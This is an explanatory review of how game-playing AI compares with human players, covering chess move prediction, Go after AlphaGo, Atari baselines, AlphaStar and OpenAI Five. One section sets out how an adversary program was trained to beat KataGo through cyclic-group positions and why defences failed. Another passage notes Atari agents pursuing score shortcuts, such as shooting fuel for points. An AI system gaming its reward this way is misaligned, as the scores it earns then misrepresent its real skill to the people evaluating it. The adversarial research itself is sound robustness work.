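Human games at that level are hard to find. Of the positions that Carlson first collected from players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% came from accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. Keeping those positions would have meant comparing machines mostly with other machines.

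### Why a stronger engine need not predict people better

As a chess engine gets stronger, it at first matches human moves more often. In the 2020 tests, Leela's best accuracy rose from 26.3% to 46.0% during training. It started low because an almost random network plays moves that no one would consider. But a stronger engine doesn't always match more human moves. Stockfish matched up to 39.1% when it looked one move ahead, 35.4% at five and 41.1% at fifteen. It plays much worse chess at eleven than at fifteen, but matched almost as many moves, 40.6%.

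Suppose in some position 45% of players at a certain level choose move A, 30% choose B, 15% choose C and 10% choose D. D is the best move. An engine that overlooks D and plays A matches 45% of the players. If the engine is made strong enough to find D, it matches only 10% of them.

The same example shows why no model can approach 100%. A perfect model of these players knows all four probabilities, but it can name only one move, so it names A and is right 45% of the time. The highest possible accuracy over many positions is the average share of the most popular move:

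$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a p_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)\right]$$

Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. This limits how accurately a model can predict human moves. The exact limit is unknown because most positions after the opening occur in only one game, so researchers can't observe how a thousand players would have handled them.

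Two players picked at random from the example would choose the same move 32.5% of the time ($0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2$). The perfect model therefore scores higher at predicting people than a real person does. A player who always made the most popular move would get the highest score for playing like a human, even though no human plays that way.

Perplexity avoids part of this problem by using all of the model's probabilities:

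$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid s_i)\right)$$

A model that always gives the human move a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The perfect model in the example would score about 3.4. Tang and colleagues report an average of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the original Maia networks. Maia-2's uncertainty is therefore about the same as in a choice among four equally likely moves.

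Variation among human players also makes engines seem less like people than they are. The strongest Leela chose the same move as real players at most 46% of the time, but it chose the same move as the Maia trained on 1900-rated players in 63% of positions. Maia picks the typical move, without the variation between individuals, and Leela's play is closer to that than to any one person's. Engines don't share a single style either. Leela and the deepest-searching Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions.

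Many mismatches between machine and human moves matter little. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model predicted human moves better when one move was much better than the next best, as when a player has to recapture a piece. When several moves are about equally good, a mismatch may be arbitrary, like a paddle's drift when the ball is far away.

### What search adds to a prediction

Tree search makes a chess engine stronger, but adding a short search to Maia, a model trained to predict human moves, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search shifts Maia's predictions towards good moves that players at the level it is modelling tend to miss.

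Carlson's program takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns from human games how far to adjust the probabilities. It also learns a small description of each player's style. Accuracy at predicting moves rose from 61.1% to 68.4% for players above 3000, and from 60.8% to 62.3% for those between 2800 and 2900. The strongest players apparently use calculation to find some moves that an engine recommends but a model of ordinary habits rates as unlikely.

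Accuracy hardly changed below 2800, but that comparison is uninformative because Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for all positions above 2800 and for only a small part of those between 2500 and 2800. With the same help, weaker players' moves might have become more predictable too. The top group also has only 105 players.

Search can even lower accuracy while making a model's play resemble a person's in other ways. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions of the past. They converted every move into a point on a map, using the board before and after it, and compared how a champion's moves and the model's were spread over the map. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two distributions and $M$ for their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

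$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\Vert\, M)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a result of 0 means that the distributions are identical.

| Model | Moves matched | Divergence from the champion |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Same, with tree search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own other games | not applicable | 0.046 |

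The model that matched the fewest moves had the most similar style by this measure. However, the divergence does not account for which position each move came from, so a model that attacks and defends as often as the champion, but at the wrong moments, could still have a very low divergence. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search may simply spread the model's moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the divergence without making the play more like the champion's.

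### Captures, checks and the edges of the board

Matching rates don't describe the moves on which people and machines disagree. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) collected 10,000 positions where a Maia network and a self-taught Leela network, both without search, recommended different moves. It then counted features that a chess book about overlooked moves associates with human blind spots.

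Maia captured, checked and castled more often than Leela, and it moved knights, bishops and queens more often. Leela more often played flank moves, which start and end within the three files nearest one side of the board. These differences fit the book's claims that people favour forcing moves, the centre and the rules taught in chess clubs.

Maia recommended backward moves about as often as Leela did, which doesn't support the book's further claim that people overlook retreats. One puzzle in the grandmaster study depended on a queen retreat that a top player rejected, and a memorable example like this can easily suggest a general bias. All of these results are indirect evidence about people, because Maia only imitates them and may not have learned all of their habits. The counts also cover only disagreements, so they can't show how often either network captures or castles overall.

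Maia's humanlike move was often better than the move chosen by a self-taught Leela network of similar strength. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela scored 0.35, counting a draw as half a win. Shoresh and Loewenstein then trained a third network to decide which of the two should move in each position, and this combination scored 0.54. Choosing between them at random gave a result between their separate scores, so the gain came from choosing which network to use in each position. Leela evidently makes different mistakes from Maia.

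### How one network plays at several levels

Maia-2 can play the same position as a novice or as an expert, depending only on the rating it receives. *Playing Dumb* asks whether it plays like a novice because it lacks knowledge or because it uses the same knowledge differently. The paper's dataset contains over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones.

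Researchers trained probes on Maia-2's activations to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by about half a percentage point across the player ratings Maia-2 imitates. When Maia-2 plays as a novice and leaves its queen under attack, its activations still contain information about the attack.

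The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which turns the last activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that most of what the network needs to find those moves is still available at the novice setting. The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism that makes Maia-2 play badly, because the rating enters the network in earlier layers and the original output layer is the same for every rating.

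The training may have produced part of the improvement. Each retrained layer specialised in positions involving one concept and lost much of its advantage on other positions. The finding also doesn't carry over to people. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict experts, so its training rewards detecting every threat, while a human beginner who loses a queen may not have seen the attack.

### Telling agents from people in real-time games

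In video games, timing and small movements can reveal that a player is a machine even if its overall strategy looks human. An agent that reads the exact screen and reacts within a few frames can clear an enemy by a single pixel. For *Evaluating Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents Autonomously Acquired with Biological Constraints* (2013), Fujii, Sato and colleagues trained agents with some human limits to play Infinite Mario Bros., a version of the Nintendo platform game. The agents received slightly wrong positions, acted after a delay and were penalized for tiring sequences of key presses. People who watched them found the constrained play more humanlike.

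These agents learned to keep their distance from enemies without being shown how a cautious person plays. Suppose an enemy moves 2 pixels per frame and the agent sees everything 12 frames (a fifth of a second) late. The enemy is then 24 pixels from where it appears to be. If the agent's estimate of the position also has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, the agent needs a further margin of 16 pixels to avoid a collision about 98% of the time. Keeping its distance therefore earns a higher score, and it looks like caution to a spectator.

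Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested human-likeness more formally in *Navigation Turing Test*. They trained agents to run to a target in a 3D action game, then showed people videos of an agent and a human player and asked which was the human. Judges could tell the agents from people. The researchers also trained classifiers to replace the judges. The best ones accurately separated human recordings from agent recordings, but couldn't reliably predict which of two agents people would find more humanlike. Detecting an agent is apparently easier than measuring how humanlike it is, since one telltale habit is enough to identify it.

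In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues designed an agent to move more like a person. Judges couldn't distinguish it from human players, although they could still identify the earlier agents. The new agent's training rewarded more than reaching the target, so its behavior doesn't show what score-only training produces.

Passing such a test is also limited evidence that an agent plays like a human. With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so judges who are right 55% of the time can't reliably be told apart from judges who are guessing. A short clip shows only ordinary play, so a Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle instead of the ball might pass easily, because judges couldn't tell from the clip which one it was following.

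### Professional Go since AlphaGo

These measurements all compare machines with people at a particular time, and people have since studied the machines. Silver says players now consider Move 37 reasonable, and professionals study and use the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero preferred. A network trained on recent games would presumably give such moves a higher probability, even if the program that first played them had not changed.

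*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier recorded games, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

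The size and timing of the improvement are strong evidence that professional play changed. The improvement is harder to interpret because a program marks the moves, so a player who memorises a similar program's usual opening will score well. Moves counted as novel include both new human ideas and moves copied from a machine, as long as nobody had played them before in a recorded game.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at a different property, which they call tension. It is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on one another, so that a single move affects several fights. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, and give the link between $i$ and $j$ the weight

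$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\, \left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\, \frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $L_0$ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. KataGo predicts who will own each part of the board, and $\Delta$ is the change in that prediction after adding a stone on a random free point. The bar denotes an average over many such stones, and $E$ reflects how vulnerable or influential each area is. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of weights. If three areas all affect one another with weight $w$, the tension is $2w$. If one becomes settled and drops out, the tension falls to $w$.

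The researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Tension around the middle of the game was slightly higher in games by Leela Zero, a self-taught Go program, than in recent professional games.

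The rise therefore began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues link this to Crazy Stone and other early programs that used tree search. This is possible, but the best programs of 2008 still needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals, so it isn't obvious what professionals would have learned from them. Whatever started the trend may also have contributed to the later peak.

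Cerioli and colleagues argue that a general improvement in skill can't explain the rise in tension, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners' games have the most because beginners start many small fights and leave them unresolved. This argument has some force, but differences between weaker and stronger amateurs who played in 2018 and 2019 may be a poor guide to how top professionals changed over 40 years. Professionals' moves haven't simply drifted towards machine habits either. Recent professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier ones did, while the programs in a mixed set of computer tournaments tended to do the opposite.

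Both studies are observational. They can show that play changed and roughly when, but they have no comparison group, because every professional lived through the arrival of strong programs. The effects of AlphaGo and of the programs people could later run at home are not easy to separate from changes in tournaments, training or who reached the top. The tension study's four-year periods make this harder, because 2016–2019 combines games from just after the match with games by players who could already consult strong programs every day.

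A better test would compare players who gained access to strong programs at different times, or examine positions where the programs' moves contradict older teaching. If the programs caused the change, players should shift towards the programs' moves in those positions soon after gaining access.

Go programs probably affect people unevenly as well. In a lecture in July 2026, Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the skill gap between Go players because the top players make better use of it, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). If he is right, a program's moves may look increasingly familiar to leading professionals but still strange to everyone else.

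## Go positions that superhuman programs misjudge

Professionals study Go programs because the programs judge most positions better than people do. But the strongest programs have badly misjudged a kind of position that amateurs can handle. Readers need to know only a few rules of Go to understand the mistake.

### Groups, liberties and rings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

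A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if its owner can't save it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without eyes trap each other, each player races to fill the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

Suppose Black's stones form a ring around a small white group, and more white stones surround the ring. Researchers call such a ring a cyclic group. Black can save it by capturing the small group first, which is easy because that group has few liberties and cannot escape. KataGo, playing Black, often moves elsewhere until White captures the ring, which decides the game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time.

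### An opponent trained to beat one program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo faced an unusual opponent under the normal rules of Go, whereas HackAtari exposes an agent's weakness by changing the game.

The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own turns, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. In its tree search, it chose its own moves in the usual way but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, which it could query without seeing the weights.

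When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the automatic scoring used here, a few hopeless stones left in an opponent's territory can stop that territory from counting. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing early was a real error.

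The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and trained a new adversary. This one learned to create cyclic groups, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It also beat KataGo without the passing fix:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
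| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the 95% range for the attack's win rate at that setting is roughly 58 to 84%. More search clearly helps, but the improvement is far too slow to make it a practical defence. The search evaluates positions with the same value head that misjudges the ring, so it may need to get close to the capture before the error disappears.

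The adversary is a poor Go player in general. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it convincingly, although *Human games*, the team's page of game records, acknowledges that the adversary was choosing moves as if its opponent were KataGo. Its success therefore measures a weakness in KataGo rather than its own strength. The formal measure is exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

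Here $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\pi'$ against the policy $\pi$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v^*$ is the average result if both sides play perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, $v^*$ is 0. A win rate of 97.3% gives an average result of 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a weak player should win almost no games against such programs, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its new opponents' replies.

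Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. The weakness therefore lies in a general type of position that a person can learn to create, not in one memorised sequence of moves.

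### What the network gets wrong about a ring

In the adversary's games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a cyclic position and on a nearly identical one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack differed from the original in much the same channels. These channels are therefore a place to look for the error, but the comparisons don't show that they cause it.

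David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a mechanism in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's convolutional layers pass information mainly between neighbouring points, so the network may count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If $e_s$ is the number of liberties beside stone $s$, the total it passes to its neighbour $t$ is

$$m_{s\to t} = e_s + \sum_{r \ne t} m_{r\to s}$$

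where the sum covers the other stones connected to $s$. (This leaves out a correction for liberties that touch two stones.) If the group has the shape of a line or a branching tree, every total stops at an end and the count is right. In a ring with $L$ liberties, a total that travels all the way round comes back as $m = m + L$, which has no solution unless $L$ is zero. Each lap through the network's layers would count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties could then count as having 12, and the network would expect it to win a race against a group with eight.

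Wu found that the error consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the white group inside remained surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts in this particular way. Wu was just over 70% confident in the general explanation.

### Three attempted defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own: from December 2022, its public training run started 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but when the researchers trained it further, it found new variants of the attack.

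The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from any two points on the board. The table shows how often newly trained cyclic adversaries won.

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
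|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

The May 2024 network lost more often than its predecessor, but it faced a different adversary, so the extra training didn't necessarily make it more vulnerable. That adversary used only 9% as much computation as the network it beat.

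The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. Another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defended version was also weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them at 4,096 visits each.

The transformer reached top human level but still lost to cyclic attacks, which is evidence that convolution alone is not to blame. The choice of network may still affect how severe the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on 24 of the adversary's games, and the attack's estimated probability of success fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. Both networks they compared had learned from human games, so this is only indirect evidence about self-taught programs.

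In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". No one seems to have published a test of KataGo's current transformer networks against a newly trained adversary, and the earlier transformer's losses are a good reason not to assume they are safe.

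### Why self-play leaves these positions untrained

Self-play trains a network on positions that its own copies reach. Wu estimates that large rings of stones whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. A network that handles every other group correctly therefore loses very little by misjudging them.

The few rings that occur may reinforce the error. Suppose Black's ring is in danger, but both copies evaluate it as safe. The copy playing White therefore doesn't attack it, so the ring survives and Black wins. Training then moves the value head further towards rating such rings as safe. Random exploration is unlikely to correct this, because the attack takes many accurate moves. If exploration finds each of five necessary moves with 5% probability, it finds all five about three times in 10 million attempts.

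An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a policy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee. Unlike the adversary's training, it never searches for the opponent that would do best against the current network.

This also helps explain why a new variant of the attack appeared after each defence. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence research, KataGo's developer lists some of the ways cyclic positions differ: the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, how many liberties each group has, and whether the group inside is alive. Ten yes-or-no features like these would give 1,024 combinations. An adversary can win by finding just one combination that the network misjudges, and then has no reason to look for others.

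Rare exceptions to common patterns also lead to misjudgments. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that doesn't use a ring, and it beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needed to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, made that capture illegal. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The shape is fairly common and normally harmless, so the network had apparently learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters.

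### Whether people have the same weakness

People have exploitable habits too, but nobody has attacked a person the way these researchers attacked KataGo, with an adversary that played huge numbers of games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter asks whether querying a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, millions of times to find a winning trick would count as beating him. A search like that might well find surprising weaknesses in a professional.

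Some related shapes also confuse people. Wu says players can at first misjudge a two-headed dragon, which is a looping group kept alive by two eyes that look false.

The objection explains why the attack was hard to find, but not why the weakness was so hard to fix. Pelrine needed only game records to learn the attack, and Wu says a person can often understand the key idea after a few examples. KataGo, however, had trained on cyclic positions for more than a year and still lost to variants that Tseng and colleagues consider easy for people. Because this training gave KataGo a chance to adapt, much of the complaint about a fixed target no longer applies.

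The errors are also unusually large. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Nate Morse, a Go teacher, tells Lantz in *Go Lives* that Shin lost the first game after an odd early move by KataGo led him to play too defensively. In the second, Shin had memorised a long corner sequence that KataGo treated as difficult for him. Even the best human player needed a head start, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had given an earlier KataGo nine stones and won. KataGo can play far better than any person and still lose to a simple plan that an amateur could stop.

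### A calm move in a lost position

When KataGo ignores a threatened ring of stones and plays a quiet move elsewhere, it is probably playing as if it had already won. Its win estimate is over 99% and collapses suddenly just before the capture, which suggests that it has not found the hidden defence a spectator might assume. The move is like the slack moves KataGo makes in games that really are won.

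Measures of importance based on KataGo's own estimates would miss the mistake. Suppose KataGo rates both the quiet move and the capture that would save the ring at +0.98. The gap between them is then zero, so the choice seems not to matter. If the quiet move actually loses and the capture wins, the true gap is 2, the largest possible.

Replaying the game with each move could reveal that difference, but only against an opponent that attacks the ring. If another copy of KataGo took over as White, it might also treat the ring as safe and not attack it, so both moves would appear to win.

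## Comparing agents with human players fairly

KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals, but an amateur who knew its weakness beat it, so whether to call it superhuman depends on what we mean by the word. Whether to call an Atari agent superhuman also depends on which human scores researchers compare it with.

### The human-normalised score

The standard measure for Atari games is the human-normalised score:

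$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

This puts games with very different scoring on one scale, so researchers can summarise an agent's results over dozens of games.

In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points. The 2015 version of DQN averaged 401.2, and the human tester in the same study averaged 31.8. DQN's normalised score is therefore 399.5 divided by 30.1, or about 1,327%. Zhang and colleagues list other human scores for Breakout, and each gives a different result for the same agent:

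| Human baseline | Human score | DQN's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Tester in the 2015 study | 31.8 | 1,327% |
| Amateurs playing a slowed game, 15-minute average | 439.7 | 91% |
| Same amateurs, best 15-minute score | 554 | 72% |
| World record | 864 | 46% |

With the record as the baseline, no agent can exceed 100%, because 864 is the highest score the game allows.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) that the usual human baseline is far below the best human play. If that baseline is 100%, the world records for 58 Atari games have a median of about 4,400%. When the researchers set the records as 100% instead, Rainbow-IQN, an improved relative of DQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in only four games.

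Comparing agents with world records instead favors humans, because a record is the best result from many attempts by dedicated players, while the agents' figures are averages over 100 consecutive games. Even among the four amateurs in the table, the best Breakout score was 26% above the average. It would be fairer to compare averages with averages and records with records.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. That shows unusual breadth, but in Breakout that baseline is only about 32 points. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman agent should also learn as efficiently as people do.

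### Time limits and slowed play

The length of a game can change an agent's score even if the agent plays the same way. In Atlantis, good agents never die, so they score about six times as much with a 30-minute limit as with a five-minute limit. People needed several hours to set the world records. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow-IQN beat one of these records with a 30-minute limit and four with no limit.

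Software can also distort scores. In Asterix, the emulator takes away a million points when the score reaches a million. A nearly perfect agent can therefore finish with a lower reported score than a weaker one that never reaches a million.

Speed matters at least as much for people. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and Zhang and colleagues put human reaction time at 250 to 300 milliseconds, or 15 to 18 frames. In one Breakout game at full speed, a player moved the paddle the right way 17 frames too late and lost a life. An agent never falls behind the game in training, because the emulator waits while its network calculates. Zhang and colleagues gave people the same advantage by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key.

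Guo and colleagues describe the resulting human scores as about 35 times as high as those in earlier research. That figure matches the average ratio of scores from single games of up to two hours to the 2015 baseline, across the 18 games that have both. The players' 15-minute averages are only about five times the baseline, so much of the 35-fold difference comes from letting one person play for much longer.

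Even the fivefold difference may not come entirely from the slower speed, because the players already knew the games and no comparable group played at full speed. But extra game time probably doesn't explain the difference. Holding down a key ran the game at 20 frames a second, so 15 minutes covered only about five minutes of ordinary play, whereas researchers often let agents play for 30 minutes.

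Slowing the game is fair when testing whether people or agents choose better actions. If the test is who plays better at the speed the designers intended, people have to play at full speed, and the agent should have a realistic human reaction delay.

### Conditions to match or state

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they observe, what actions they can take, how much they have practised, what recorded knowledge they can use, how much they can compute, how emotions affect them and how much common sense they have. The paper concludes that a completely fair contest would need a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

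This is probably true, but it doesn't make comparisons useless. A comparison only has to control the differences that its conclusion depends on, and state the others. For most games, the important conditions are these:

| Condition | What to match or state |
|---|---|
| Practice | Hours or games played beforehand, including similar games |
| Observation | Pixels or lists of facts, the part of the game in view, and how many past frames the player receives |
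| Reaction time | The delay between an event and the response, and how much it varies |
| Actions | The highest rate over a short period, the precision and the available commands |
| Rules | The version, any banned features, time limits and what counts as the score |
| Adaptation | Access to the opponent's earlier games, the number of games, and whether each side can learn between them |
| Computation | Thinking time, tree search, hardware and outside tools |

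The amount of practice is the hardest thing to equalise. Atari agents often train on 200 million frames, about 926 hours of play at normal speed, or nearly 39 days without a break. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 240 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day.

People have much less practice at the game than agents do but far more experience of everything else, so adjusting the hours of play can't make their experience equal. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents playing Riverraid shoot fuel containers for immediate points instead of collecting them, which would let them fly for longer. A person who knows what fuel is for can see this mistake without practice.

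Canaan and colleagues point out that in contests between people, we usually treat extra practice as part of a player's skill. An agent's long training therefore doesn't invalidate a claim that it plays better than people, though it does undermine a claim that it learns better.

The rules used in training also matter. Some Atari agents receive a signal each time they lose a life, which gives them information that the score doesn't. Others can use only the joystick commands that affect the game they are playing. Toromanoff and colleagues removed both aids from Rainbow, the agent that Rainbow-IQN builds on, and made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence. Under these conditions, Rainbow's median score, measured as a percentage of the way to the world record, fell from 4.20% to 2.61%.

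Counting every reward as +1 during training can also make an agent's score misleading. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents trained this way in Bowling learn to avoid strikes and instead knock the pins down one by one, so their low scores are a poor measure of how well they could bowl.

In board games, observation and reaction time hardly matter. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and this didn't affect how well it played Go. Preparation matters more. Deep Blue, a chess program built with expert help, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its team had prepared openings specifically for him, although none of them came up. Kasparov complained that he should have had access to the program's earlier games.

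One could also argue that a person should get spare boards to try out moves on, since the program can search. Canaan and colleagues take this argument to an absurd conclusion, in which the person gets a copy of the program and plays its moves. Contest organisers have to limit the help a person can get, and they should state that limit.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

The best-known disputes about fairness concern two strategy games played in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, which had first learned from human matches, had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. According to Canaan and colleagues, this version could see the whole map at once, except for areas that are also hidden from human players. DeepMind then required AlphaStar to move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost a live game to MaNa. The camera may have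 contributed to the loss, but one game is very weak evidence.

The main complaint was that AlphaStar could control many units at once with inhuman efficiency. Limiting its average number of actions per minute wouldn't solve this. Suppose a program takes 250 actions during a ten-second battle and 30 during the other 50 seconds of a minute. Its average of 280 actions a minute sounds like a professional's, but during the battle it acts 25 times a second.

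DeepMind set a tighter limit for the version of AlphaStar it described in October 2019, which could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and also had to use the camera. This version placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. The limit prevents long bursts of actions but doesn't make each action less precise, so the program's rank still doesn't measure strategy alone.

Canaan and colleagues also cite the argument, made in defence of the original AlphaStar, that a program meant to lead to useful technology should exploit its advantages. That is a reasonable aim for research, but a win that depends on those advantages isn't good evidence of better strategy.

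OpenAI Five learned by self-play to control a team of five in Dota 2, where each player controls one character. It received information such as the remaining health of every visible unit, while a person has to click on each unit to read this information. It could also specify an ability and a target without aiming a mouse.

OpenAI gave its program OpenAI Five a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which favours the program because people are often much slower when a situation is complicated. In the Atari game Frostbite, a player took 217 milliseconds to choose an action in a simple situation and 1,158 in a harder one. A constant delay of 200 milliseconds is like having a person's fastest reactions all the time. Critics noted that OpenAI Five interrupted spells and combined its heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

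OpenAI also simplified the rules at first by limiting the choice of heroes, leaving out a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and giving each player an invulnerable courier. It later dropped most of these restrictions but kept the limited choice of heroes. The program lost to professionals in August 2018, then beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019. The win is strong evidence of skill at the restricted game, but professionals had learned to play with many more heroes.

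OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be about 6 in $10^{23}$. That team must have been far stronger than the typical opponent or have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. A short exhibition match gives people little chance to find such a weakness, so a high win rate there may overstate how hard a program is to beat.

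Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a two-stone head start in July 2026. The handicap helps measure the gap in strength between them, rather than only showing who is stronger. But three games are too few to measure it precisely, and Shin's memorised corner sequence shows the value of preparing for an opponent that doesn't learn between games.

### Tests on unfamiliar games

Some newer tests avoid unequal practice by using games that neither the agents nor the human players have seen. The strongest results come from language models, which learned from enormous amounts of human text and can reason in words before they act. Because they weren't trained only on a game's score, their results don't show what an agent trained that way can do.

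The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. The games are turn-based, so reaction time doesn't matter.

The test measures how many actions a player needs. According to ARC Prize, the score for a level is

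$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

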